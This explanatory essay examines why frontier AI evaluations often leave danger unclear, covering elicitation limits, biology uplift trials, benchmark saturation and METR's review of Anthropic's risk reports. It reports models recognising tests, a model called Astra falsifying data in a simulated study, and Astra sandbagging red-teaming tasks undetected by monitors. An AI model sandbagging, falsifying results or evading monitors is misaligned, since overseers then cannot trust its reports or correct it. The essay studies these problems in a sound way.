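Apollo has twice told a developer that its tests were not enough to judge a model. In January 2026, it had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 and found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model often said that it was being tested, and Apollo thought that learning much about its alignment would require substantial further experiments. These would have taken a long time, so Apollo gave Anthropic no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card and released Opus 4.6 in February.

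Apollo published results for Astra but concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified nothing in a further 20,000 runs where the instructions explained that false data would harm the models' welfare.

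An evaluator that withholds a verdict avoids giving false reassurance, but it does not change the release decision, and both companies went ahead with release. If the companies had required positive evidence of good behaviour, "no conclusion" would have counted against release. Neither treated it that way, so in practice a model that is good at spotting tests faces one less obstacle to release than a model that is caught misbehaving.

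### Sandbagging

A model could also spoil a test by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. This matters most for capability evaluations, where a low score is reassuring. Sandbagging can also undermine safety research if a company relies on its models to do that research.

In 2025, AISI tested whether experts could detect sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably tell them apart from normal models. Further training on a correct example often brought out the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

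OpenAI's tests of Astra had a similar result. When instructed to underperform in an evaluation, the model could do so without alerting monitors built to catch sandbagging. Because Astra was following instructions, this doesn't show that it tends to sandbag. But it does mean that OpenAI could not count on its monitors to catch the model if it ever underperformed unprompted.

Before the launch, AISI had looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research in a simulated AI company and found none. Two months after the launch, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI had found Astra underperforming on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI's monitors had mostly failed to detect this.

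The explanation may be fairly innocent. OpenAI had trained Astra hard to avoid helping with attacks, and red-teaming can look much like the work it learned to refuse. But a model that objects to a task should refuse openly, so that someone else can do it. If it quietly does the task badly, researchers may conclude that a system is safe because a weak attack on it failed.

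## Why do tests often leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous?

A low score can mislead even when a model isn't underperforming on purpose, because testers can show that a model has an ability far more easily than they can show that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes this asymmetry and its consequences.

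A model's success on a test sets a lower bound on its ability. To argue that a model is safe, a company usually needs an upper bound, a level that the model's ability does not exceed. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current tests cannot provide one, because testers have no principled way of knowing whether they have drawn out everything a model can do.

In a set of hacking tests called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one common type. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. Anyone who had treated the 5% as the limit of the model's abilities would have badly underestimated it.

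### What 60 failures show

Suppose testers give a model 60 independent attempts at dangerous tasks and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 5%, the chance of 60 failures would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same upper limit, so lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

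A low success rate may be no comfort if an attacker can keep trying:

| True success rate | Chance that all 60 test attempts fail | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 55% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 39% |

A model with a 1% success rate would pass this test more often than not, but an attacker who used it for 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Repeated attempts matter less when each one is slow, expensive or likely to get the attacker caught.

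The 5% limit also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. If the 60 attempts were really 10 attempts at each of six tasks, the testers have sampled only six tasks. In the worst case, where repeating a task adds no information, they can be 95% confident only that the model would fail at least 61% of similar tasks. The calculation assumes the same level of elicitation throughout, so more attempts with the original set-up would not have shown what GPT-4 Turbo could do with better tools.

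Barnett and Thiergart think testers could in principle get around this problem for misuse, because they only need to find more of a model's abilities than any attacker could, not all of them. Testers can gain an advantage by using a version without refusals or training the model further on dangerous tasks, as long as attackers can't do the same. They lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights. The problem is harder for a model that acts on its own, because it may be better at using its abilities than the testers are at finding them.

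### Biology and the "zone of ambiguity"

Quick tests are most informative while models still fail them. A model that cannot answer questions about viruses is unlikely to guide an amateur through making one, so a low score is fairly reassuring if the testers have tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. A high score removes that reassurance without showing that the model could guide anyone through weeks of difficult laboratory work.

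Anthropic's quick biology tests no longer support a strong case that the risk is low, but they are too weak to support a strong case that it is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

The September 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.1 are typical. The model scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged about 0.22. It also passed the mark Anthropic considers notable on both longer virology tasks. These tests help assess whether a model has reached the CB-1 threshold, meaning that it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded only that the model's abilities "may cross" this threshold, but it still applied the matching protections.

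### A trial with 153 novices

The obvious way to find out whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work is to test them in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous biology requests.

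For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a common research virus in place of a dangerous one. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

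The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

So few people finished that the result leaves it unclear whether AI helped. It is compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. By a rough calculation, they would have needed more than 600 participants to detect it 80% of the time.

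Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and AI users got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, which includes no effect.

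The participants may also have got less out of the models than a practised user would. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

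Newer models became available before the trial ended, but participants had little time to use them. They gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before it. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

Anthropic made the same complaint that month about "an extensive wet-lab trial" (one with real biological materials) that it had supported. It said the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic did not name the trial, but it may well have been this one, since one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found.

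A larger trial would give a clearer answer, but it would probably take longer to organise, so its results would apply to even older models. It could still help check the quick tests. If a model with a certain virology score gave novices little help in the laboratory, a similar score from a new model would be less alarming, at least if the new model was no better at explaining things to beginners.

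### Tests that only resemble the threat

Researchers would call this a question of validity, meaning whether a test measures what its users want to know. Validity is difficult partly because a test usually copies only one piece of a threat. In the AI Security Institute's study, leading models greatly improved non-experts' odds of writing a workable virus protocol, but Hong and colleagues found no clear difference when people had to do the laboratory work. The findings are compatible, but someone who had seen only the first study would probably have expected a much larger effect in the second.

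The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The error can go in either direction. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model may do much better in the real world than in a controlled test, because people can try approaches that the testers never considered.

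A model's test score can be only loosely connected to how dangerous the model is. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to design pieces of DNA that could get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The automatic scoring may reject some designs that would work and accept others that would never produce a functioning virus. Anthropic now doubts that the scores are good evidence of whether the designs would be biologically viable, and plans to drop the test.

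Expert ratings can also be hard to interpret because experts disagree. Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts thought using the model was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it 0, which means no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Averaging these ratings would hide the disagreement and greatly understate the help available to an attacker who used the model as skilfully as the first two.

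Contamination also makes a test less informative. It means that a model has seen the test's questions or answers in training, so it can remember a solution instead of working one out. This was probably one reason OpenAI's Astra did so much worse on recent software flaws than on older ones. Researchers can avoid contamination by using questions that nobody has answered yet. But a commenter on *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR employee, points out that this works only once for each problem, because the solution may then enter the training data of later models.

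Contamination weakens even the lower bound, since a model that remembers an answer has not shown that it could find one. An artificial test can also weaken it. In a test of how well it could run an influence campaign, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the model had persuaded simulated people, not real ones, and the test was no longer hard enough to tell strong models apart. A success proves that a model can complete the test, but whether it could also cause the harm depends on how closely the test resembles the real task.

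### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's higher biology threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for its earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

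In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence from the model's system card. Teams of scientists had 16 hours to complete a demanding research task with the model's help. One task involved viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

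Other results were less impressive. No team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still relied on papers that were only superficially relevant, and it overestimated how original its ideas were.

People could cite the near doubling in expert time saved as a reason to worry about the model, or its poor plans as a reason to worry less. The feasibility scores seem more relevant to CB-2, because a world-leading specialist should know which plans could work. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but he complains that Anthropic has not made clear what kind of higher number would have changed its mind.

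He also thinks that some future model, or some new way of using one, will suddenly overcome these weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Barnett and Thiergart explain why tests might miss it. Early warning depends on models showing milder forms of an ability some time before the dangerous form. The warning comes too late if both forms appear together, or if the gap between them is shorter than the gap between tests.

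An existing model can suddenly become more dangerous. Anthropic argued that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because of its weaknesses, including poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. If someone found a way to catch those mistakes automatically, the risk from a model that Anthropic had already released could suddenly increase, much as GPT-4 Turbo became a better hacker.

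However, Anthropic released versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months and tested each one. Frequent testing makes it less likely that a large change between tests will go unnoticed, provided the tests can detect it. It does little about a new technique that appears after a model's release, unless the company retests that model.

### Running out of hard tests

A test is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. It can then no longer show how far a model is from a dangerous level, or whether a new model is much better than the last. By early 2026, Mythos Preview had saturated one of Anthropic's standard hacking tests, and METR was having similar trouble with its measure of autonomy.

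METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes about half the time. By early March 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of measuring it. A model that can handle 66-hour tasks might raise quite different concerns from one that struggles after five hours, but METR could not tell from its tests which kind of model Opus 4.6 was.

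Testers can write harder tasks, but doing so is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of a test with 50 new 32-hour tasks. Having two people attempt each task, to establish how long it takes a human, would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Models may also saturate the new test before it is finished. The essay predicts that if progress continues at the same rate, by mid-2027 no test from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models.

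When Opus 4.6 saturated Anthropic's tests for automating AI research, the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. They said no. They were probably well placed to judge, but according to the essay, outsiders may understandably distrust a company's survey of its own staff.

METR has since built longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Much of research has no answer a computer can check. Choosing a promising direction, for example, may look like a mistake for months before it produces results.

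METR also tried tasks that require more judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked models to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that the models still lack something important for research. But the results depend on human graders, who are slower than automatic checks and may disagree. As with other failures, a better set-up might also have produced a useful evaluation.

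Evaluators can remain unsure even when a company gives them better access. One of Anthropic's tests for dangerous research automation is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a large amount of internal evidence, and Mowshowitz reports its estimate as a speed-up of about 1.9 times, potentially up to 3. That range includes values on both sides of 2, so it leaves unclear whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

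Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for research automation. They disagree partly about numbers and partly about what the threshold means, because a company could nearly double its pace with a model that cannot replace its researchers. In a separate evaluation before the release, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but expressed uncertainty.

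### Acting on doubt, and what it costs

One reply is that a company does not need a clear answer if its rule is to add protections whenever it cannot rule out danger. Anthropic has followed this rule in biology. It protects its recent models as if they had reached CB-1, although it cannot say with full confidence that they have. It also restricted some advanced biology research on Mythos 5 and 5.1, even though it judged both to be below CB-2.

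The reply is good when the protections have few drawbacks, which depends partly on how many harmless users they affect. Anthropic sells its strongest model to everyone as Claude Fable and, with fewer safeguards, to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos. When a request to Fable 5 touched on a restricted topic, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

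When very few users are dangerous, safeguards that trigger in even a few per cent of sessions will mostly affect harmless users. As an invented example, suppose the safeguards trigger in 4% of a million sessions, and 10 of the million involve someone trying to make a weapon. The safeguards will trigger in 40,000 sessions, of which at least 39,990 don't involve anyone trying to make one. The safeguards may still be worthwhile, because one prevented attack could save many lives and most of the other users only get a slightly worse answer. But they are much more of a hindrance to a biologist whose daily work touches on restricted topics.

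In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model still refused to help with fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic may have learned to block dangerous requests more precisely, or complaints may have made it less cautious. The 85% figure doesn't show which, because it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the looser safeguards would miss.

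Vetting further reduces the burden of restricting a model when the evidence of danger is uncertain. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. A legitimate laboratory then has to complete some paperwork and wait. This makes the restriction much easier to sustain than a ban for everyone, though it works only as well as the vetting does.

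This doubt is also unlikely to go away. If tests cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do, and each new model is more capable than the last, a company that adds protections when in doubt will rarely find a reason to remove them. Its tests will then have little effect on whether it protects a model, although they can still help it decide how strict to be and what to block. Leaving a filter in place indefinitely is acceptable, but a halt to training that might never end is much less so.

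A policy of taking precautions before a danger is confirmed also binds only those who adopt it. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It could add classifiers to its own models on suspicion alone, but a competitor that would lose customers or a minister who would have to defend a new law can reasonably ask for evidence that the danger is real. If they wait for a clear result, it may come very late. Barnett and Thiergart say that tests can show the latest point at which someone must act, and by then a model with the dangerous ability already exists.

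## Do companies' published reports support their safety claims?

When tests leave it unclear how dangerous a model is, the developer has to argue that the results justify its decision. Outsiders can judge that argument only from what the company publishes, mainly the system card released with each model. A good report would let a reader who distrusts the company follow the reasoning from the test scores to the conclusion that the model is safe to release, and see where that reasoning might be wrong.

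In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that readers could not use the results in reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic to check the companies' safety claims. The companies concluded that most of their models lacked dangerous abilities, though many of the published results showed strong performance. They usually did not explain how the results supported that conclusion, or what result would have changed it.

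One of his examples is OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have put them at its High level. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on the first, which OpenAI described as nearing saturation, and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. A reader could reasonably conclude that o3 had already reached the High level. OpenAI may have had good reasons to disagree, but it did not give them or say what score would have counted as reaching that level.

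OpenAI's conclusion may still have been right, since the trial with 153 novices that summer found no clear benefit from the leading models of the time. But readers couldn't have determined from OpenAI's report whether the conclusion was right.

Stein-Perlman's complaint about Claude 3.7 Sonnet concerns elicitation. Anthropic tested the model on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and it scored 0.24. The previous version scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, but METR had already got 0.51 from it on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, in which case 0.24 was a poor guide to the most that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do. The way a company counts attempts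 can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Stein-Perlman wanted companies to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds, and he thought explaining this should be easy. He also wanted better elicitation and some way to hold companies to account, but accepted that these would take more effort.

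### Scoring the reports

Stein-Perlman says some of his examples are cherry-picked. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) more systematically compared three reports from the same spring, on o3, Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that all three researchers had helped to write. It has 28 criteria, such as whether a company gives the number of questions, describes how it graded the answers and reports how well human experts did. The comparison counts 23 because some criteria are alternatives to each other. Two of the researchers scored most tests independently, then all three settled the disagreements and invited the companies to object.

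OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 at best, and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. A report that combined the best practice from all three on each criterion would have at least partly met 16 of 23.

Some of the omissions affected what the results seemed to show. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other studies, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the rest. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. It used a multiple-choice version with one right answer per question. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, which requires a model to pick every right answer.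 On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. No company gave an example question or a full account of its elicitation, and none specified the evidence that would have led it to a different conclusion. Anthropic came closest on the last point because it published thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how they combined.

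Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, still does not make clear how much weight each test carried. In one trial, people with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high at planning how to acquire a biological weapon as those with only the internet, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. On two sets of virology tasks, later Claude models scored above the threshold of 0.8. Anthropic gave all these models its stronger protections, so the mixed results did no harm.

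Reed and colleagues think a company could fix this without rigid cut-offs. It could publish an indicative set of results that would substantially raise its estimate of the risk, and revise the set as it learned more.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reports disclose who ran a test, what access they had, and what arrangement they had with the developer. It scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on nine items, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well at describing what the testers evaluated (1.25), but much worse on the testers' access and resources (0.35) and on how they were chosen and paid (0.15). No report listed conditions that would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

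Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. All seven scored zero on the item covering selection, payment and conflicts of interest, although readers value these evaluators largely for their independence.

Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, who said that other evaluators use these documents more than policymakers do. Policymakers have little time and often read them only for the main points, so they are unlikely to notice a missing detail.

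Both scoring exercises measured how complete the reports were. A company could meet every criterion and still draw the wrong conclusion, so someone also has to check the reasoning. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a completed checklist does not establish that the evidence supports the claim.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

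By 2026, Anthropic had published much more of its reasoning for outsiders to check. Its February Risk Report explains why the company considered each of four catastrophic risks low. Its April report on the risks from Claude Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change the assessment, and its July system card for Claude Opus 5 has one on the reasoning behind the company's judgement about AI research. Stein-Perlman had asked for explanations of this kind.

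METR examined one part of the February report in detail. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI takes over research and development, so that fields such as weapons or AI itself advance faster than society can cope with. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as "very low". Its argument went roughly as follows:

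1. The danger becomes serious when AI can do nearly everything people do to advance research in an important field.
2. AI research is the field that Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early indicator for the others.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 cannot replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
4. The risk from Opus 4.6 and weaker models is therefore very low.

The third step needed evidence, but most of Anthropic's tests no longer provided much. Opus 4.6 had saturated or nearly saturated most of one internal set of research tasks. On another set, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had planned to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if a model scored below 0.6. A score above 0.6 doesn't show that a model is equivalent, but Anthropic could no longer use the test to argue that Opus 4.6 wasn't. Plots of its models' improvement suggested steady progress over the previous year,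 but Anthropic had low confidence in them.

The remaining evidence was a survey of 16 staff, none of whom, Anthropic reported, believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic had not published the survey questions but gave them to METR, and the questions made the result look much weaker.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Even 16 answers of "Unlikely" would therefore not show that the chance was very low.

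Five of the 16 respondents had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been forecasting something else or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so anyone who had underestimated the model had no such chance to reconsider. One of the five did not directly answer the question even after the follow-up, and Anthropic had counted that missing answer as a no. The accurate result was 15 answers of "below 50%" and one missing answer.

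METR graded each problem by how much it affected the conclusion:

| Problem METR found | Severity |
|---|---|
| No argument that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| The survey's lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
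| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant |
| Follow-up conversations may have biased the answers | Minor |
| The survey's wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
| Anthropic left out that the survey assumed only "modest" improvements to tools | Minor |

Even a perfect survey would not have resolved the problem that AI could speed up research without fully automating it. METR imagines AI systems that do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. Such systems would not fully replace Anthropic's researchers, but progress could still become dangerously fast.

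METR doubts staff judgement because its earlier randomised trial of AI's effect on software developers' productivity made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

### An inadequate argument for a conclusion that may be true

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low" but concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that rating. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had had to rely on Anthropic's published evidence alone.

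METR relied mainly on evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately given METR examples of the model's mistakes and other information that pointed towards lower risk, but METR did not think this was enough without the outside evidence.

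This position is coherent, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But the evidence from months of public use did not exist in February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and rated the risk. That evidence supports the rating in hindsight, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good reason to be so confident at the time.

METR thought better of another Anthropic report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR said Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

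### What Anthropic changed

METR gave Anthropic two versions of the automated research review on 27 April. The original covered the report as it stood. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections, disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest". METR dropped those two problems from the updated version and no longer had any complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence. The other seven problems and the main verdict remained, since clearer wording could not supply the missing evidence. When METR published both versions in May, it still expected the corrections and recommended reading the original.

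Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, under an arrangement the two organisations were still piloting. It didn't use the veto or remove any text. METR wants future arrangements to let a company redact sensitive details but not block a review.

Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, partly filled the gaps, possibly in response to METR's review. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a new test, CoBench, which measures how many of Anthropic's past internal technical problems a model can diagnose. Anthropic thinks a model scoring 85% could fully substitute for its research staff, and its best internal model scored 62.8%. Readers can dispute the 85% threshold, but they at least know which score should worry Anthropic. The company also looked for signs that AI was speeding up research in other fields, such as biotechnology and robotics, though its robotics estimate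 came from one interviewee.

Anthropic was also more open about its doubts. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it was less confident about its strongest internal model than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

Mowshowitz was impressed by how much Anthropic had disclosed, but less impressed by its arguments that misaligned models posed little risk. He had expected stronger arguments, and these left him slightly less confident that the risk was low. He also found that Anthropic sometimes conceded a version of his objection without changing its conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report.

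A careful review of an argument can still miss a false premise. In February, Anthropic listed its classifiers among its protections against biological weapons. In August, it disclosed that for about eleven months, until April 2026, these classifiers had not covered a large body of its contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this the most serious item in the report. METR had not reviewed the sections on biological weapons, but studying the reasoning in them probably would not have revealed the gap. Finding it required checking which conversations the classifiers covered.

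### Should an unjustified assumption stop development?

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to list and justify every assumption behind a safety claim that rests on evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications. If a developer failed to provide the list, or the experts found its justifications inadequate, development would have to stop, just as it would after a dangerous test result.

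The claim that an existing model is safe depends on three assumptions: that the testers have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail to cause the real harm, and that the testers have drawn out enough of the model's ability. Forecasts about future models need seven more assumptions, including that milder abilities will appear long enough before dangerous ones for testers to notice.

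Such a list could have helped with Anthropic's automated research argument. Its second step assumes that AI research is a good early indicator for other fields. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly, with evidence comparing how close different fields were to automation. If Anthropic had been required to justify the assumption, it would have had to look for that evidence before publishing.

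Barnett and Thiergart's list of assumptions is much easier to defend than their rule about stopping. They think several of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, especially for AI that acts on its own. If applied strictly, their rule would probably have halted development of the most advanced AI as soon as it took effect. That may be the right outcome for someone who thinks the next model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, but someone who thinks the danger is small or some years away would see it as giving up large benefits because of gaps in an argument whose conclusion is probably true, as METR thought it was for Opus 4.6.

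Barnett and Thiergart also want the assumptions behind high-risk systems to hold "with very high probability". This is demanding when there are many assumptions, because small doubts about each one can add up to serious doubt about the whole argument. If an argument needed ten independent assumptions and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be only about 60%. At 99% each, it would be about 90%. These figures are not the chance that the model is safe, because a model can be harmless even if some of the assumptions are false.

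A more moderate rule would match the response to the stakes. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends that assessors base the evidence they require on how severe an error would be, whether people could reverse it and what alternatives exist. Under this rule, a company might respond to an unsupported assumption by restricting access or running another test, and would halt development only if a mistake could be catastrophic and nothing milder would be enough. Because this rule requires more judgement, it matters a great deal who applies it.

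### The costs of publishing more

Some published details could help attackers or misaligned models. A list of all the ways a model might cause harm could give a terrorist ideas, and Barnett and Thiergart would let developers withhold such material from the public. In August, Anthropic disclosed what share of several kinds of internal activity its monitors check. Future models may learn such figures in training, which could help a misaligned one guess where it is least likely to be caught.

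Other details are commercially valuable, such as the methods a company uses to get the best performance from its models. Anthropic (2025) removed both kinds of material from the public version of a pilot risk report, but showed METR and an internal review team the full text and asked them whether the redactions were appropriate. Reed and colleagues similarly recommend that a company share the full details of its elicitation methods with an independent party, who then publicly confirms that the testing followed good practice. In sample questions, a company can black out the name of a pathogen and still show what kind of knowledge the test requires.

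Fuller reports also take time, which evaluators often lack before a launch. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the extra work could take resources away from testing, particularly in small organisations.

These risks justify some secrecy, but not most of the gaps that METR found. Anthropic could have revealed that the lowest option in its survey was "below 50%" without helping a terrorist or a competitor. It could also easily have added a lower option, such as the "below 1%" that METR suggested.

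A company may have another reason to publish less, because critics can only find flaws in what they can see. If the public judges companies by how many flaws reviewers have found, the most secretive ones will look best. METR found the miscounted answer because Anthropic had shared the details of its survey. Reed and colleagues chose their three reports partly because these were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published too little to compare or had released no report at all for their leading models.

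## Why might a company go ahead despite a worrying result?

A company can test its model well, interpret the results correctly, publish them in full and still release the model. It bears most of the burden of holding back, because it loses sales and its rivals catch up, while most of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on other people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks of AI worse.

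### Two companies with the same test result

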